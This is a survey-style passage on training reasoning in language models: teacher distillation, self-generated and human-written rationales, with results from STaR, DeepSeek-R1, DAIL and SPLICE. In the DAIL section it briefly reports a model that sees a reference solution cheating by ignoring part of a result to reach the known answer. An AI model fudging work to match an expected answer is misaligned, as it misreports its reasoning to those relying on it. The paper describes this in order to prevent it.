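$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\text{loss}_{\text{rationale}}$$

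The weight λ sets how much the rationales count. After training, the student can answer at once without writing any reasoning, so the rationales serve only to improve what it learns about each question. The smallest student's accuracies on the full datasets, in percent, were:

| Training of the 220-million T5 | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
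| Rationale and answer as one text | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Two tasks, PaLM's rationales | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |
| Two tasks, a 20-billion model's rationales | 89.1 | 48.2 | 63.3 | 63.0 |

The first two datasets test whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, and SVAMP has arithmetic word problems. The usual format, with the rationale written before the answer, barely helped this small student. The two-task format helped on every dataset, but by more than three points only on ANLI. A teacher 27 times smaller than PaLM gave most of the benefit on every dataset except SVAMP.

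The savings in data were larger than those margins suggest. On e-SNLI, a student trained with rationales on an eighth of the examples beat one trained on answers alone with all of them. On the other three datasets, rationales reduced the number of examples needed by 75%, 25% and 20%. Hsieh and colleagues also reported that a 770-million-parameter student trained on 80% of ANLI outperformed PaLM. This is weak evidence about reasoning in general, because the student was trained specifically for the task, while PaLM is a general model that had been given only a handful of worked examples.

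### The objection that imitation copies style

These students learned one narrow task at a time, but by 2023 developers were claiming that an open model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's output could nearly match ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

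Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the students did no better than the base models they started from, and adding more imitation data didn't help. The students improved in style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, the student with the most training 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One student gave a confident, well-organized but entirely wrong list of the differences between two reinforcement-learning algorithms.

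Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its abilities from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use the abilities it already has. Imitating a better-informed model might do harm by training the student to guess. They thought developers would gain more from building better base models. Applied to rationales, the objection is that a student will learn to write "first" and "therefore" in the right places without getting better at finding the next step.

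However, the paper's own results suggest that this conclusion has a limit. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% on a test of factual questions. Training it on the broad mix of conversations lowered that to 15%, but training it on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test raised it to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. So imitation worked when the data focused on the ability being tested. The broad mix contained some coding and plenty of general chat, but it was not a systematic collection of worked solutions, and the paper acknowledges that better ways of collecting data might change the result.

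A fair test of rationales would use full solutions to hard problems and a score that a confident tone can't raise. The AIME provides such a score, since a student model that has learned only the style of mathematical writing should fail it.

### One base model trained two ways

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large-scale test of this kind. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1 and added no reinforcement learning afterwards. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading non-reasoning model at the time.

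That result is hard to explain as style. But the same student's results also support part of what Gudibande and colleagues argued. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require expert knowledge, it scored 33.8% to GPT-4o's 49.9%. Training on R1's traces had taught it to work through competition problems, but hadn't given it the physics and chemistry knowledge that a model of its size lacked. The quality of the base model mattered as well. On the AIME, the students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6%.

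DeepSeek then asked whether a student could have done as well without a teacher. It took the base model Qwen2.5-32B and trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, using only the model's own attempts. The scores, in percent, were:

| Test | Reinforcement learning on own attempts | Fine-tuning on R1's samples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 47.0 | 72.6 |
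| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The student trained on R1's samples scored higher on every test. Its lead was under three points on MATH-500, where both students were close to the maximum score, and over 25 points on the AIME, or nearly eight problems out of 30. This matches the prediction that a teacher helps most on hard problems. The other student was also competitive, doing about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size that scored 50.0% on the AIME.

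But DeepSeek did not match the two students' problems, the number of solutions they trained on, or the computation spent. The training method also differed, as one student imitated fixed solutions and the other learned from rewards. Fine-tuning the second student on 800,000 of its own filtered solutions would have been a cleaner test of the effect of the text's source.

The biggest imbalance in the comparison is that it leaves out the work of making the teacher. R1 came from a base model with 671 billion parameters, about 20 times the student's size, and went through two stages of reinforcement learning. As an indication of scale, R1-Zero trained on 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions. R1's training also began with several thousand examples chosen for their readable, human-like reasoning. The student inherited the results of all this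 training. The omission hardly matters to a developer who can use R1, since it has already been trained, but it matters a lot to the question of where reasoning ability comes from. DeepSeek itself concluded that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear how poorly small models do by themselves. DeepSeek reports that early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gain on the AIME, and that the models began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. Yet Qwen2-Math-7B, which had extra training in mathematics, reached 22.3% after about 10,000 updates, while the instruction-following version of the same model scored 7.9%. Size alone therefore can't have been the obstacle. Whether a model's own attempts were worth learning from probably depended on what the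 base model already knew.

### How few traces are enough

Two projects from 2025, s1 and LIMO, suggested that imitation can work with far fewer than 800,000 samples, which a sceptic could call the "unwieldy" amount of data that Gudibande and colleagues had said it would take. *Prompting Test-Time Scaling Is A Strong LLM Reasoning Data Augmentation* (Bsharat and Shen, 2025) reports that both projects used roughly 1,000 carefully chosen, difficult problems and presented the result as a competitive alternative to huge datasets. Du and colleagues used as few as 20 traces. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists s1's dataset among several that established fine-tuning on a reasoning model's traces as a way to teach reasoning without any reinforcement learning of the student.

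Bsharat and Shen used even fewer problems. They took 90 from the AIME exams of 2022 to 2024 and had DeepSeek-R1 solve each one ten times under slightly different instructions, one of which promised a $200,000 tip for a better solution. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the 900 resulting traces. They claim in their title that 90 samples can beat 1,000, which is true if a sample means a problem, but the two training sets contained almost the same number of traces.

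On the 2024 AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student beat s1 by 23 points, but its training data included problems from that year. On the 2025 AIME, a cleaner test, it beat s1 by almost 27 points (eight problems) and s1.1, an updated version of s1, by 3.3 points (one problem). So a small, narrow set of teacher solutions can match a more varied set of similar size, but there is little evidence that it does better.

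Results like these support the case for teachers by suggesting that a student needs few teacher traces. They also weaken it, because 1,000 solutions are too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch, so the student must have had most of what it needed before it saw them. Gudibande and colleagues had made much the same point about fine-tuning in general.

### Fairer comparisons in 2026

Several experiments from 2026 hold more things equal than DeepSeek did, and they don't all favor the teacher.

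*$\pi^2$* (2026) comes closest to changing only the source of the rationales. Its student, gpt-oss-20b, is an open OpenAI model with a setting for reasoning effort, and it was trained to answer questions that require reasoning over long texts. Fine-tuning on traces from two larger models raised its average score at low effort from 37.95 to 42.23, and fine-tuning on its own traces for the same collection of questions raised it to 42.35. So the larger teachers gave no advantage at low effort, and the benefit must have come from the questions or from practice at the task. At high effort, training on its own traces did not improve the student's score, which was 48.9 before and 47.46 after. The paper's explanation is that the student at high effort already had the patterns of thinking in its own traces but lacked some of those in traces from the larger gpt-oss-120b. If so, a teacher becomes useful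 once the student can gain no more from its own traces.

The best 2026 result for teachers over reinforcement learning comes from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeReason*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on one set of problems in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. They deliberately chose a modest teacher, an instruction-following model of the same size as the student. Accuracies in percent were:

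| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average of four general reasoning tests | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 37.6 | 20.0 | 15.4 | 80.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers only | 41.8 | 22.0 | 17.6 | 82.6 |
| Fine-tuning on easier problems, then reinforcement learning on harder ones | 43.8 | 22.1 | 18.0 | 84.1 |

The base model averaged 27.9 on the four general tests, so both methods helped a lot. The teacher's advantage on the AIME was less than one problem but consistent, and it was larger on a second training set (23.3% against 14.0% on the 2025 AIME). Hu and colleagues think imitation is the more direct way to learn formulas and facts, which a model is unlikely to discover by trial and error.

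Teacher strength could still explain the result even though the teacher was the same size as the student, because the teacher had already had further training that the base model lacked. Answer length is another possible cause. After fine-tuning, some of the student's answers ran to about 4,200 tokens, whereas the base model's were about 1,200.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite. They too trained each student both ways on the same questions, using students from several model families. The teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts led to a higher average score on three mathematics tests, including GSM8K and MATH-500, than fine-tuning on the teacher's answers in every case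 except Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The two results may differ because the premises held better in one experiment than in the other. Students can often solve school and competition problems of this level on their own, so a teacher saves them little searching, and a 14-billion-parameter teacher has much less to offer than R1 did. Hu and colleagues' problems covered mathematics but also biology, history and business, where trial and error is a poor way to acquire knowledge. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differ in their students, teachers and tests, and Hu and colleagues found an advantage for the teacher in mathematics too.

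The two papers do agree that fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and then using reinforcement learning works better than either method alone. Hu and colleagues found this on the general tests, and Javaheri and colleagues found it with students of up to 3 billion parameters. Havrilla and colleagues had used human solutions in place of the teacher's answers, fine-tuning Llama-2 students on them before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek left out reinforcement learning for its students but expected it to help substantially, so they might have scored even higher with it.

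A teacher's solution can also help during reinforcement learning, as a partial hint. The developer puts the beginning of the teacher's trace in the prompt, and the student finishes the solution. This can make hard problems solvable for the student, and the hint shrinks to nothing as training goes on. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) compares this method with plain imitation, using Qwen3-1.7B and the same 128 hard problems and teacher traces for both. Fine-tuning on the full traces raised the student's average score by 3.0 points, while two versions of the hint method raised it by 9.0 and 10.5. With only one trace for each of the 128 problems, the fine-tuned student soon memorized them, so a larger dataset might narrow the gap.

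## The case for human-written rationales

Self-generated and teacher-written rationales both require a model that can solve the training problems. If no available model can solve a problem, the rationale must come from a person who has solved it. Such problems are becoming rarer, and human solutions to contest problems now matter mainly to developers working with weaker models.

People can also check both the reasoning and the answer. A filter that checks only the answer lets through rationales that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and it is no use for proofs, where the argument is the solution. Human text is independent of any model. A student trained on a model's rationales may copy that model's recurring mistakes. People make plenty of mistakes too, but they are unlikely to make exactly the same ones.

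These arguments depend on the rationales being written carefully by people who know the subject. The datasets researchers have used vary a lot in how well they meet that condition.

### How people wrote the main datasets

CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations) is the weakest of the well-known sets. Raters in Zelikman and colleagues' study preferred STaR's rationales to those in CoS-E. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected it through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. For each CommonsenseQA question, one worker saw the options and the correct answer, highlighted the relevant words in the question, and wrote a short explanation. Software rejected explanations that had fewer than four words or only copied the question or an option. The researchers also replaced formulaic explanations,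 such as those calling the answer the only obvious option. A worker who made some effort could still pass these checks with a bad explanation.

Many explanations revealed the answer. The correct option appeared in 58% of them, and a classifier that received the explanation and the options, but not the question, chose correctly 84.5% of the time. Giving the classifier human explanations during training but not at test time raised its accuracy from 63.8% to 65.5%. Its accuracy reached 72.6% with explanations from a language model that Rajani and colleagues had trained on the human ones. The classifier had the model's explanations at test time too, so the higher accuracy isn't evidence that the model explained better than people.

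ECQA, released in 2021, has longer explanations for the same questions as CoS-E, covering why the right option is right and the others are wrong. Raters found useful background knowledge in far more of ECQA's explanations than of CoS-E's. Sun and colleagues judged CoS-E even more harshly after one of them read all 1,221 explanations in its development set. About 88% added no background knowledge. Roughly half of those leaked the answer, and the rest gave neither background knowledge nor the answer (for example, "This word is most relevant").

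A subtler fault in ECQA is that every explanation starts with the correct option. Sun and colleagues trained a T5 model on the explanations in their original order. Given new explanations in the same order, it answered 97.8% of questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 76.3% when the researchers shuffled the sentences. The model had apparently learned to rely on which option came first.

Cobbe and colleagues took more care with GSM8K, partly because of flaws in earlier mathematics datasets. They note that the 100,000 algebra problems from 2017 reused templates and had weak quality control, and that about 30% of a corrected subset still contained inconsistencies. For GSM8K, freelancers wrote the first thousand problems and solutions, and the data-labelling company Surge AI helped to collect the rest. The writers were told to explain as much as possible in their own style. Other workers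 then solved every problem again, and the researchers fixed or discarded any problem whose answers disagreed. When they repeated the check on a smaller set, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems.

That procedure filters human-written solutions by their final answers, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that subtle errors may be more common than 1.7%. Language models also contributed to GSM8K. GPT-3 suggested questions, which the writers could use unchanged, and a fine-tuned model helped to insert the annotations that mark where a calculator does the arithmetic.

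MATH pairs contest problems with full solutions in a consistent format. The solutions suit readers who already know contest mathematics. In one example from Hendrycks and colleagues, the solution replaces cos²(π/8) with (1 + cos(π/4))/2 without naming the half-angle formula. A trained contestant will recognize the formula, but a weak model has to learn the step without being given the reason for it.

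Hendrycks and colleagues also got many solutions from little human writing. They wrote 100 scripts that each generated about 50,000 exercises, and 37 of them also produced full worked solutions. They added over 100,000 problems with solutions from the teaching site Khan Academy. With this extra pretraining, a model with 0.1 billion parameters did about as well on MATH as a fine-tuned model 130 times larger, although both solved only about one problem in twenty.

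### Human explanations against a small model's

Sun and colleagues trained one T5 model to write explanations in the style of CoS-E and another in the style of ECQA, then showed raters crowdsourced human explanations and generated ones for 120 questions. For CoS-E, raters found background knowledge only in the human explanation 28% of the time and only in the generated one 20% of the time. For ECQA, the figures were 43% and 22.5%.

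They also trained T5 models to answer questions with an explanation as part of the input. A model that never saw explanations scored 57%. The others scored as follows, in percent, when every training question came with an explanation:

| Explanations in training | Explanations at test time | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 78.5 | 96.6 |
| Generated | Human | 76.7 | 93.4 |
| Generated | Generated | 43.9 | 44.6 |
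| Human | None | 48.2 | 38.1 |

Sun and colleagues' results only slightly support their conclusion that generated rationales are a weaker training signal than human ones. Scores fell by two or three points when generated explanations replaced human ones in training, and by more than 30 when they replaced them at test time. The human explanations also had an unfair advantage at test time, because their writers knew the answer and the T5 models did not.

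A cleaner result comes from the 59 CoS-E questions whose explanations gave background knowledge without leaking the answer. Accuracy on these questions rose from 41% to 60% when the model was given the explanations at test time and had seen explanations for 5% of its training questions. This is weak evidence, since the gain is about 11 more correct answers, but it suggests that the content of a good human explanation can help.

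None of this applies easily to a student model that has to write its own reasoning. The last row of the table is closest to that situation, and there the human explanations did harm because the model had learned to depend on text it no longer had. The T5 models also wrote poorly by later standards.

### Fifty problems solved by former competitors

A better test would use expert authors, hard problems and a student that reasons in writing. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, ran one. They chose 50 problems from an online mathematics forum, ranging from the level of the AIME to that of the US national olympiad. Their volunteers were former competitors, by then students, professors and engineers. The volunteers wrote solutions and revised them three times, each time trying to make them better training text:

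1. In the first version, they recorded their thinking in great detail, with instructions not to imitate reasoning models.
2. They then divided each solution into labelled phases, including a restatement of the problem, a straightforward attempt, an obstacle introduced by "But wait...", and another approach.
3. Next they added a phase that tried special cases or a much simpler version of the problem, as a teacher might suggest to a pupil.
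4. Last, they put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. People usually write up a solution after finding it and often state a conclusion before the reasons for it.

The researchers fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each version. For comparison, they used traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size, choosing one correct trace per problem at a length close to that of the human solutions. They also took thousands of correct solutions to the same problems from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a sibling of the student that follows instructions but is not a reasoning model. The test had 256 problems from two American contests held in 2024 and 2025. Scores are in percent:

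| Training text | Solutions | Average tokens | pass@1 | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Human, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Human, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Human, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Version 4, edited by the sibling | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8 | 18.0 |
| Version 4, edited by the sibling with QwQ examples | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
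| Sibling's own solutions | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3 | 14.8 |
| Sibling's own, prompted with QwQ examples | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| QwQ's traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3 | 33.6 |

The student scored 17.1% after training on just 20 of QwQ's traces, compared with 11.7% for the specialized 72-billion-parameter mathematics model that the researchers used as their yardstick. After training on the human solutions, the student scored about the same as the untrained base model did with 20 QwQ traces in its prompt (5.4%). None of the three revisions improved on the first version.

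Du and colleagues think inconsistency is part of the reason. Several people wrote the human solutions, each in a different way, and 50 examples may be too few for a student to learn the common pattern. Model-written text is much more uniform. Two results fit this explanation. The sibling's edits made the human solutions more uniform and roughly doubled the score in the better case. The student trained on the first human version also did about as well by majority vote as the one trained on the sibling's solutions, which suggests that it had similar ability but used it less reliably.

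The researchers also changed the QwQ traces to find out why they worked. Removing the ten most common phrases like "but wait" barely changed the score (18.7%). Using only 10 problems, with five traces for each, did no harm (21.2%). Fifty traces that ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones (21.2%). Asking the sibling to add self-checks or corrected mistakes to its own solutions left the score between 11.1% and 12.4%. Du and colleagues conclude that the student learns from the structure of the reasoning, which the volunteers and the sibling failed to reproduce even when they added its outward signs.

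The result with wrong answers weakens the argument for human checking, at least for a set this small. The student was probably learning how to approach a problem, which a failed attempt can show as well as a successful one. Correctness could matter more in a large set meant to teach facts and methods.

The experiment has other limits. It shows only that 50 human solutions failed with one student. Students with 7 and 14 billion parameters barely benefited even from QwQ's traces, so the contrast between sources depends on the student's size. The researchers also chose the training settings using QwQ's traces and kept them for everything else. Human solutions might have needed different settings, and the settings made a large difference. The student trained on QwQ's traces scored only 6.5% with a learning rate ten times higher and 8.5% with one ten times lower. Solutions written by one author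 in a consistent style would be a fairer test, and Du and colleagues remain hopeful that carefully curated human reasoning could work.

### Having the student expand the expert's solution

If human solutions fail because of their form, a developer could keep the mathematics and change the form. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, do this with a method called Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL). They argue that expert solutions are written to teach people and leave out steps that a reader can fill in. For example, a geometry solution might use the fact that an angle is acute without proving it. A model trained to copy such solutions learns to skip steps it still needs. The solutions also show none of the searching and backtracking that a reasoning model does.

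DAIL therefore has the student rewrite each solution. It gives a frozen copy of the student the problem and the expert's solution, and instructs it to work through the problem as if for the first time, proving everything from scratch. Mendes and colleagues report lengths for only one student, whose expanded solutions were about four times as long as the originals.

Reasoning models tended to mention the reference solution in their rewrites, so for these models the researchers split the writing between the student and a copy of it that can see the solution. The student, which can't see the solution, proposes each token. If the copy gives that token a probability of at least 0.8, the token stays. Otherwise the copy supplies one of its own. This keeps the trace close to how the student normally writes, because the expert's solution changes only the tokens that the copy replaces.

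A model that can see the solution is also tempted to cheat. In one rewrite, it ignored the irrational part of a result in order to arrive at the known answer. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the student to do the same, so DAIL uses a different loss:

$$\text{loss}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,r_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,s,r_{<t})\big)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,r_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\tilde s,r_{<t})\big)\right]$$

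Here x is the problem, r the expanded solution, s the expert's solution, and π_ref the frozen copy. The symbol s̃ stands for a list of the results in the expert's solution, without the reasoning between them. For the person's muffin solution, the list would contain the answer 8 and the numbers 3, 24, 2 and 4. A model with only this list has to jump from one number to the next. The first term pulls the student towards what the copy would write with the full solution, and the second pushes it away from what the copy would write with only the list. Mendes and colleagues set γ to 0.1, so the second term has much less weight than the first.

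In their main experiment, the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the training set was 417 old AIME problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts, with solutions written by members of an online mathematics community. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@128, in percent:

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | BeyondAIME | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 / 33.5 | 4.1 / 41.0 | 9.8 / 51.7 |
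| Reinforcement learning on the 417 problems | 7.7 / 32.8 | 4.2 / 40.0 | 9.0 / 53.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on over 40,000 problems | 7.7 / 27.8 | 4.9 / 27.0 | 12.0 / 41.7 |
| DAIL on the 417 problems | 6.4 / 37.8 | 4.3 / 46.0 | 8.8 / 63.3 |

With DAIL, the student solved seven more of the 60 AIME problems at least once in 128 attempts, but its first answer was no more likely to be right. The gain is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt.

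Fine-tuning directly on the expert solutions made the student worse, and so did STaR's rationalization, which gives the model only the final answer as a hint. These results are the best evidence here for the human contribution. On problems this hard, the student needed the expert's argument as well as the answer, and it had to put that argument into its own words. Without the second term of the loss, the student still gained three of the five points on BeyondAIME.

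The method also worked on proof problems, where rationales can't be filtered by their final answers. Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen3 reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 669 olympiad proof problems, using solutions by a coach of the US olympiad team. The trained models used half as many tokens as the original models and achieved about the same pass@128.

A student must already be fairly capable to expand an expert's solution. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, gained nothing from DAIL. A strong teacher would have done about as well as DAIL. With the same number of training tokens per example and a limit of 4,096 tokens on the student's output, traces from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave a pass@128 of 55%, compared with 49% for DAIL, though DAIL was ahead at the shortest limit. Stronger models could solve all of these problems, so the experiments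 simulate the situation in which only people have the solution.

### Using human solutions to repair a model's traces

A human solution can also help without any model rewriting it. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi et al., 2026) uses one as a reference for correcting a teacher model's work as the teacher writes. The method, SPLICE, uses a 4-billion-parameter student, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model as the teacher, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a tutor. Only the tutor can see the human solution, which it first breaks into steps.

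1. The teacher writes a reasoning trace and a final solution.
2. The tutor compares the final solution with the reference. If it is sound in several repeated judgements, the trace goes into the training set.
3. If not, the tutor finds the last paragraph of the trace that made progress, and the program deletes everything after it.
4. The tutor writes a hint towards the next missing step, in the teacher's style, and the teacher continues from there.

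The hints come in five strengths. The weakest states the next goal in one line, and the strongest carries out the single step on which the teacher is stuck. The hints get stronger after an attempt that makes no progress and weaker after one that does. Reasoning models often ignore text inserted into their own traces. For 200 tokens after each hint, the program therefore prevents the teacher from ending its reasoning or writing words like "Wait" and "Actually", which it tended to use to dismiss the hint.

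Mahdavi and colleagues ran this on 2,500 AIME and olympiad problems, with reference solutions from the same online community that Mendes and colleagues used. The teacher solved 768 unaided and another 1,362 with hints, so the human solutions raised coverage from 31% to 85%. The researchers removed 121 traces with obvious defects and compared three versions of the student:

| Student's training set | AIME 2024–2026, percent correct | Mean proof score out of 7 | Proof attempts scoring at least 6, of 1,440 |
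|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's traces for all 2,500 problems, unedited | 60.6 | 0.97 | 20 |
| Only the 768 that the teacher solved unaided | 59.9 | 1.04 | 29 |
| SPLICE traces | 64.4 | 1.15 | 41 |

The gain on the AIME has a 95% interval of 1.0 to 6.9 points. The student still did poorly on the 45 proof problems, but it wrote twice as many nearly complete proofs. Keeping only the teacher's successes helped much less, because it left out the harder problems that the tutor's hints had made solvable.

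The human solutions did not produce this result alone. The tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is stronger than both the teacher and the student, and none of the training sets separates its contribution from that of the references. Mahdavi and colleagues haven't measured how weak the tutor could be and still help. They argue that comparing an attempt with a reference is much easier than solving the problem, which would let a tutor work on problems it can't solve itself. If so, human references could remain useful for the hardest problems, but these experiments used contest problems and don't test that.

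### How much of the solution a person needs to write

Full human rationales still make sense as training text when the student can hardly solve anything and no teacher is available. Havrilla and colleagues' Llama-2 models, which were in this situation, learned more from human solutions than from their own. The evidence suggests that human rationales are a worse choice for a capable student. Mendes and colleagues found that imitating them directly was harmful, and Singh and colleagues had earlier found that PaLM 2 models learned more from their own solutions than from the human ones in MATH. The form of human text seems to explain much of this, since the same solutions became useful once the student had expanded them.

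A developer with a capable student should probably treat a human solution as a reference. It is worth paying for when the student and every available teacher fail on a problem, or when the task has no final answer to check. In both cases the writer has to get the argument right but doesn't have to spell out every step or imitate a model's way of thinking. Du and colleagues' volunteers tried to do those two things over three rounds of revision, and it didn't help.

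It is less clear how far this extends beyond mathematics. Mendes and colleagues tried DAIL on difficult healthcare questions, using expert answers and the grading criteria as the reference, and the student's overall score stayed at 0.16. DAIL did better on mazes and other puzzles, but a program can produce the reference solutions for those, so no expert is needed.

For problems that a model can already solve sometimes, people need to supply only the question and a reliable answer, and the student or a teacher can write the rationale. Models can write questions and answers too, as GPT-4 and Gemini did for Setlur and colleagues, but human checking is probably most valuable for these. A wrong answer in the key makes the filter reject every correct solution to that problem and keep only solutions that reach the same wrong answer, while a clumsy rationale spoils only one training example.

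## Whether fit to the student matters more than correctness or teacher strength

The student in the DAIL experiments learned from human solutions only after expanding them in its own words. Fit may explain this, because a student might learn more from text it already assigns a high probability. If fit were all that mattered, a student would learn most from its own solutions, a stronger teacher would have no advantage, and wrong answers would do little harm. Each of these predictions has held in some experiments but not in others.

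### Six versions of the same training data

Ren and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of human, teacher and self-generated rationales. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on up to 1,000 problems from each of GSM8K, the algebra part of MATH, and ECQA, using six kinds of solution. Two were the human solutions and GPT-4's. The other four involved Mistral itself:

- Own correct solutions: Mistral tried each problem five times, and the researchers kept one correct attempt at random.
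- Own solutions plus human ones: where all five attempts failed, the researchers used the human solution.
- Reworded human solutions: Mistral rewrote each human solution in its own style, and the researchers dropped rewrites with a wrong final answer.
- Corrected attempts: GPT-4 fixed the errors in Mistral's attempts while changing as little of the text as possible.

Accuracies in percent were:

| Training text | GSM8K | MATH algebra | ECQA |
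|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 18.5 | 50.4 |
| Human solutions | 43.4 | 20.6 | 68.0 |
| Student's own correct solutions | 44.9 | 25.7 | 58.6 |
| Student's own, plus human ones where it failed | 49.1 | 22.7 | 57.8 |
| Human solutions reworded by the student | 51.0 | 19.6 | 69.0 |
| Student's attempts corrected by GPT-4 | 56.2 | 31.4 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4's solutions | 59.7 | 30.2 | 72.2 |

On GSM8K, training on either the human solutions or the student's own improved accuracy only slightly over no training. The two results differed by 1.5 points, or about 20 of the 1,314 test problems. Rewording the human solutions added 7.6 points, although only 73.7% of the rewrites passed the answer check. The rewriting used no stronger model, so the gain must come from the wording or from which problems had rewrites that passed the check.

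On algebra, only 24% of the rewrites were kept, so Ren and colleagues also trained on the original human solutions to the same 240 problems. Training on the originals gave a score of 17.4%, and training on the rewrites gave 19.6%. This comparison controls for the problems, but the difference is only about 17 test questions.

The unequal sets also put the student's own solutions at a disadvantage, because they leave out every problem the student failed five times. Filling those gaps with human solutions raised the GSM8K score from 44.9% to 49.1% but lowered the algebra score from 25.7% to 22.7%, so the missing problems explain part of the shortfall on GSM8K and none of it on algebra.

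On ECQA, the human explanations beat the student's own by more than nine points. Each question has five options, so five blind guesses include the right one 67% of the time. Ren and colleagues found unsound reasoning in many of the student's accepted explanations, and familiar wording evidently didn't make up for it. The reworded human explanations, which started from better content, scored 69.0%.

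The results for GPT-4's own solutions are the hardest to explain by fit. Averaged over these three datasets and two programming ones, these solutions had a perplexity of 3.81 under Mistral, compared with 2.47 for the corrected attempts. If fit alone decided the outcome, the corrected attempts should have been the better training text on every dataset. They were better on algebra and one of the programming datasets, but GPT-4's own solutions were better on GSM8K and ECQA. Errors in the corrected attempts may be part of the reason, because GPT-4 often failed to fix an attempt properly when it had to keep most of the text.

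Extra detail doesn't explain GPT-4's lead. Ren and colleagues also had GPT-4 expand the human GSM8K solutions into detailed steps. The expanded solutions were longer than those GPT-4 wrote from scratch (315 tokens on average, compared with 180), but the student trained on the expanded solutions scored only 50.6%.

### The same content in different words

Ren and colleagues also tried to vary the wording alone. They had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 answer each question and then paraphrase the answer, and sorted the versions into one set with low perplexity under the student and one with high perplexity. The low-perplexity set did better by 0.1 to 10.7 points in all 12 comparisons (two teachers, two students and three datasets). Mistral scored 30.3% on algebra after training on GPT-4 solutions with a perplexity of 2.10, and 23.1% after training on those with a perplexity of 4.66.

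The accuracies for Claude's low-perplexity sets match those for its original answers exactly in all six cases, so the comparison was probably between original answers and reworded copies. Rewording can damage a solution as well as make it less familiar, so the result is weaker evidence for fit than it would be if the two sets meant the same thing, as intended.

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reword the human solutions in MATH for smaller Gemma students, with instructions not to add anything. The 2-billion-parameter student's score on MATH-500 rose from 17% to 20%, and the 9-billion-parameter student's rose from 30% to 37%. Chandra and colleagues attribute the gains to better fit.

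Paraphrasing improved the measured fit only slightly, though, lowering perplexity from 3.996 to 3.873, or about 0.03 in loss per token. At the start of training, the smaller student's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on correct solutions written by the 27-billion model, a gap of 0.29. If the two measurements are comparable, paraphrasing closed about a tenth of the gap in fit. Yet it closed half of the accuracy gap for the smaller student, which scored 23% with the teacher's own solutions. The larger student scored higher with the paraphrases than with the teacher's solutions (37% against 34%).

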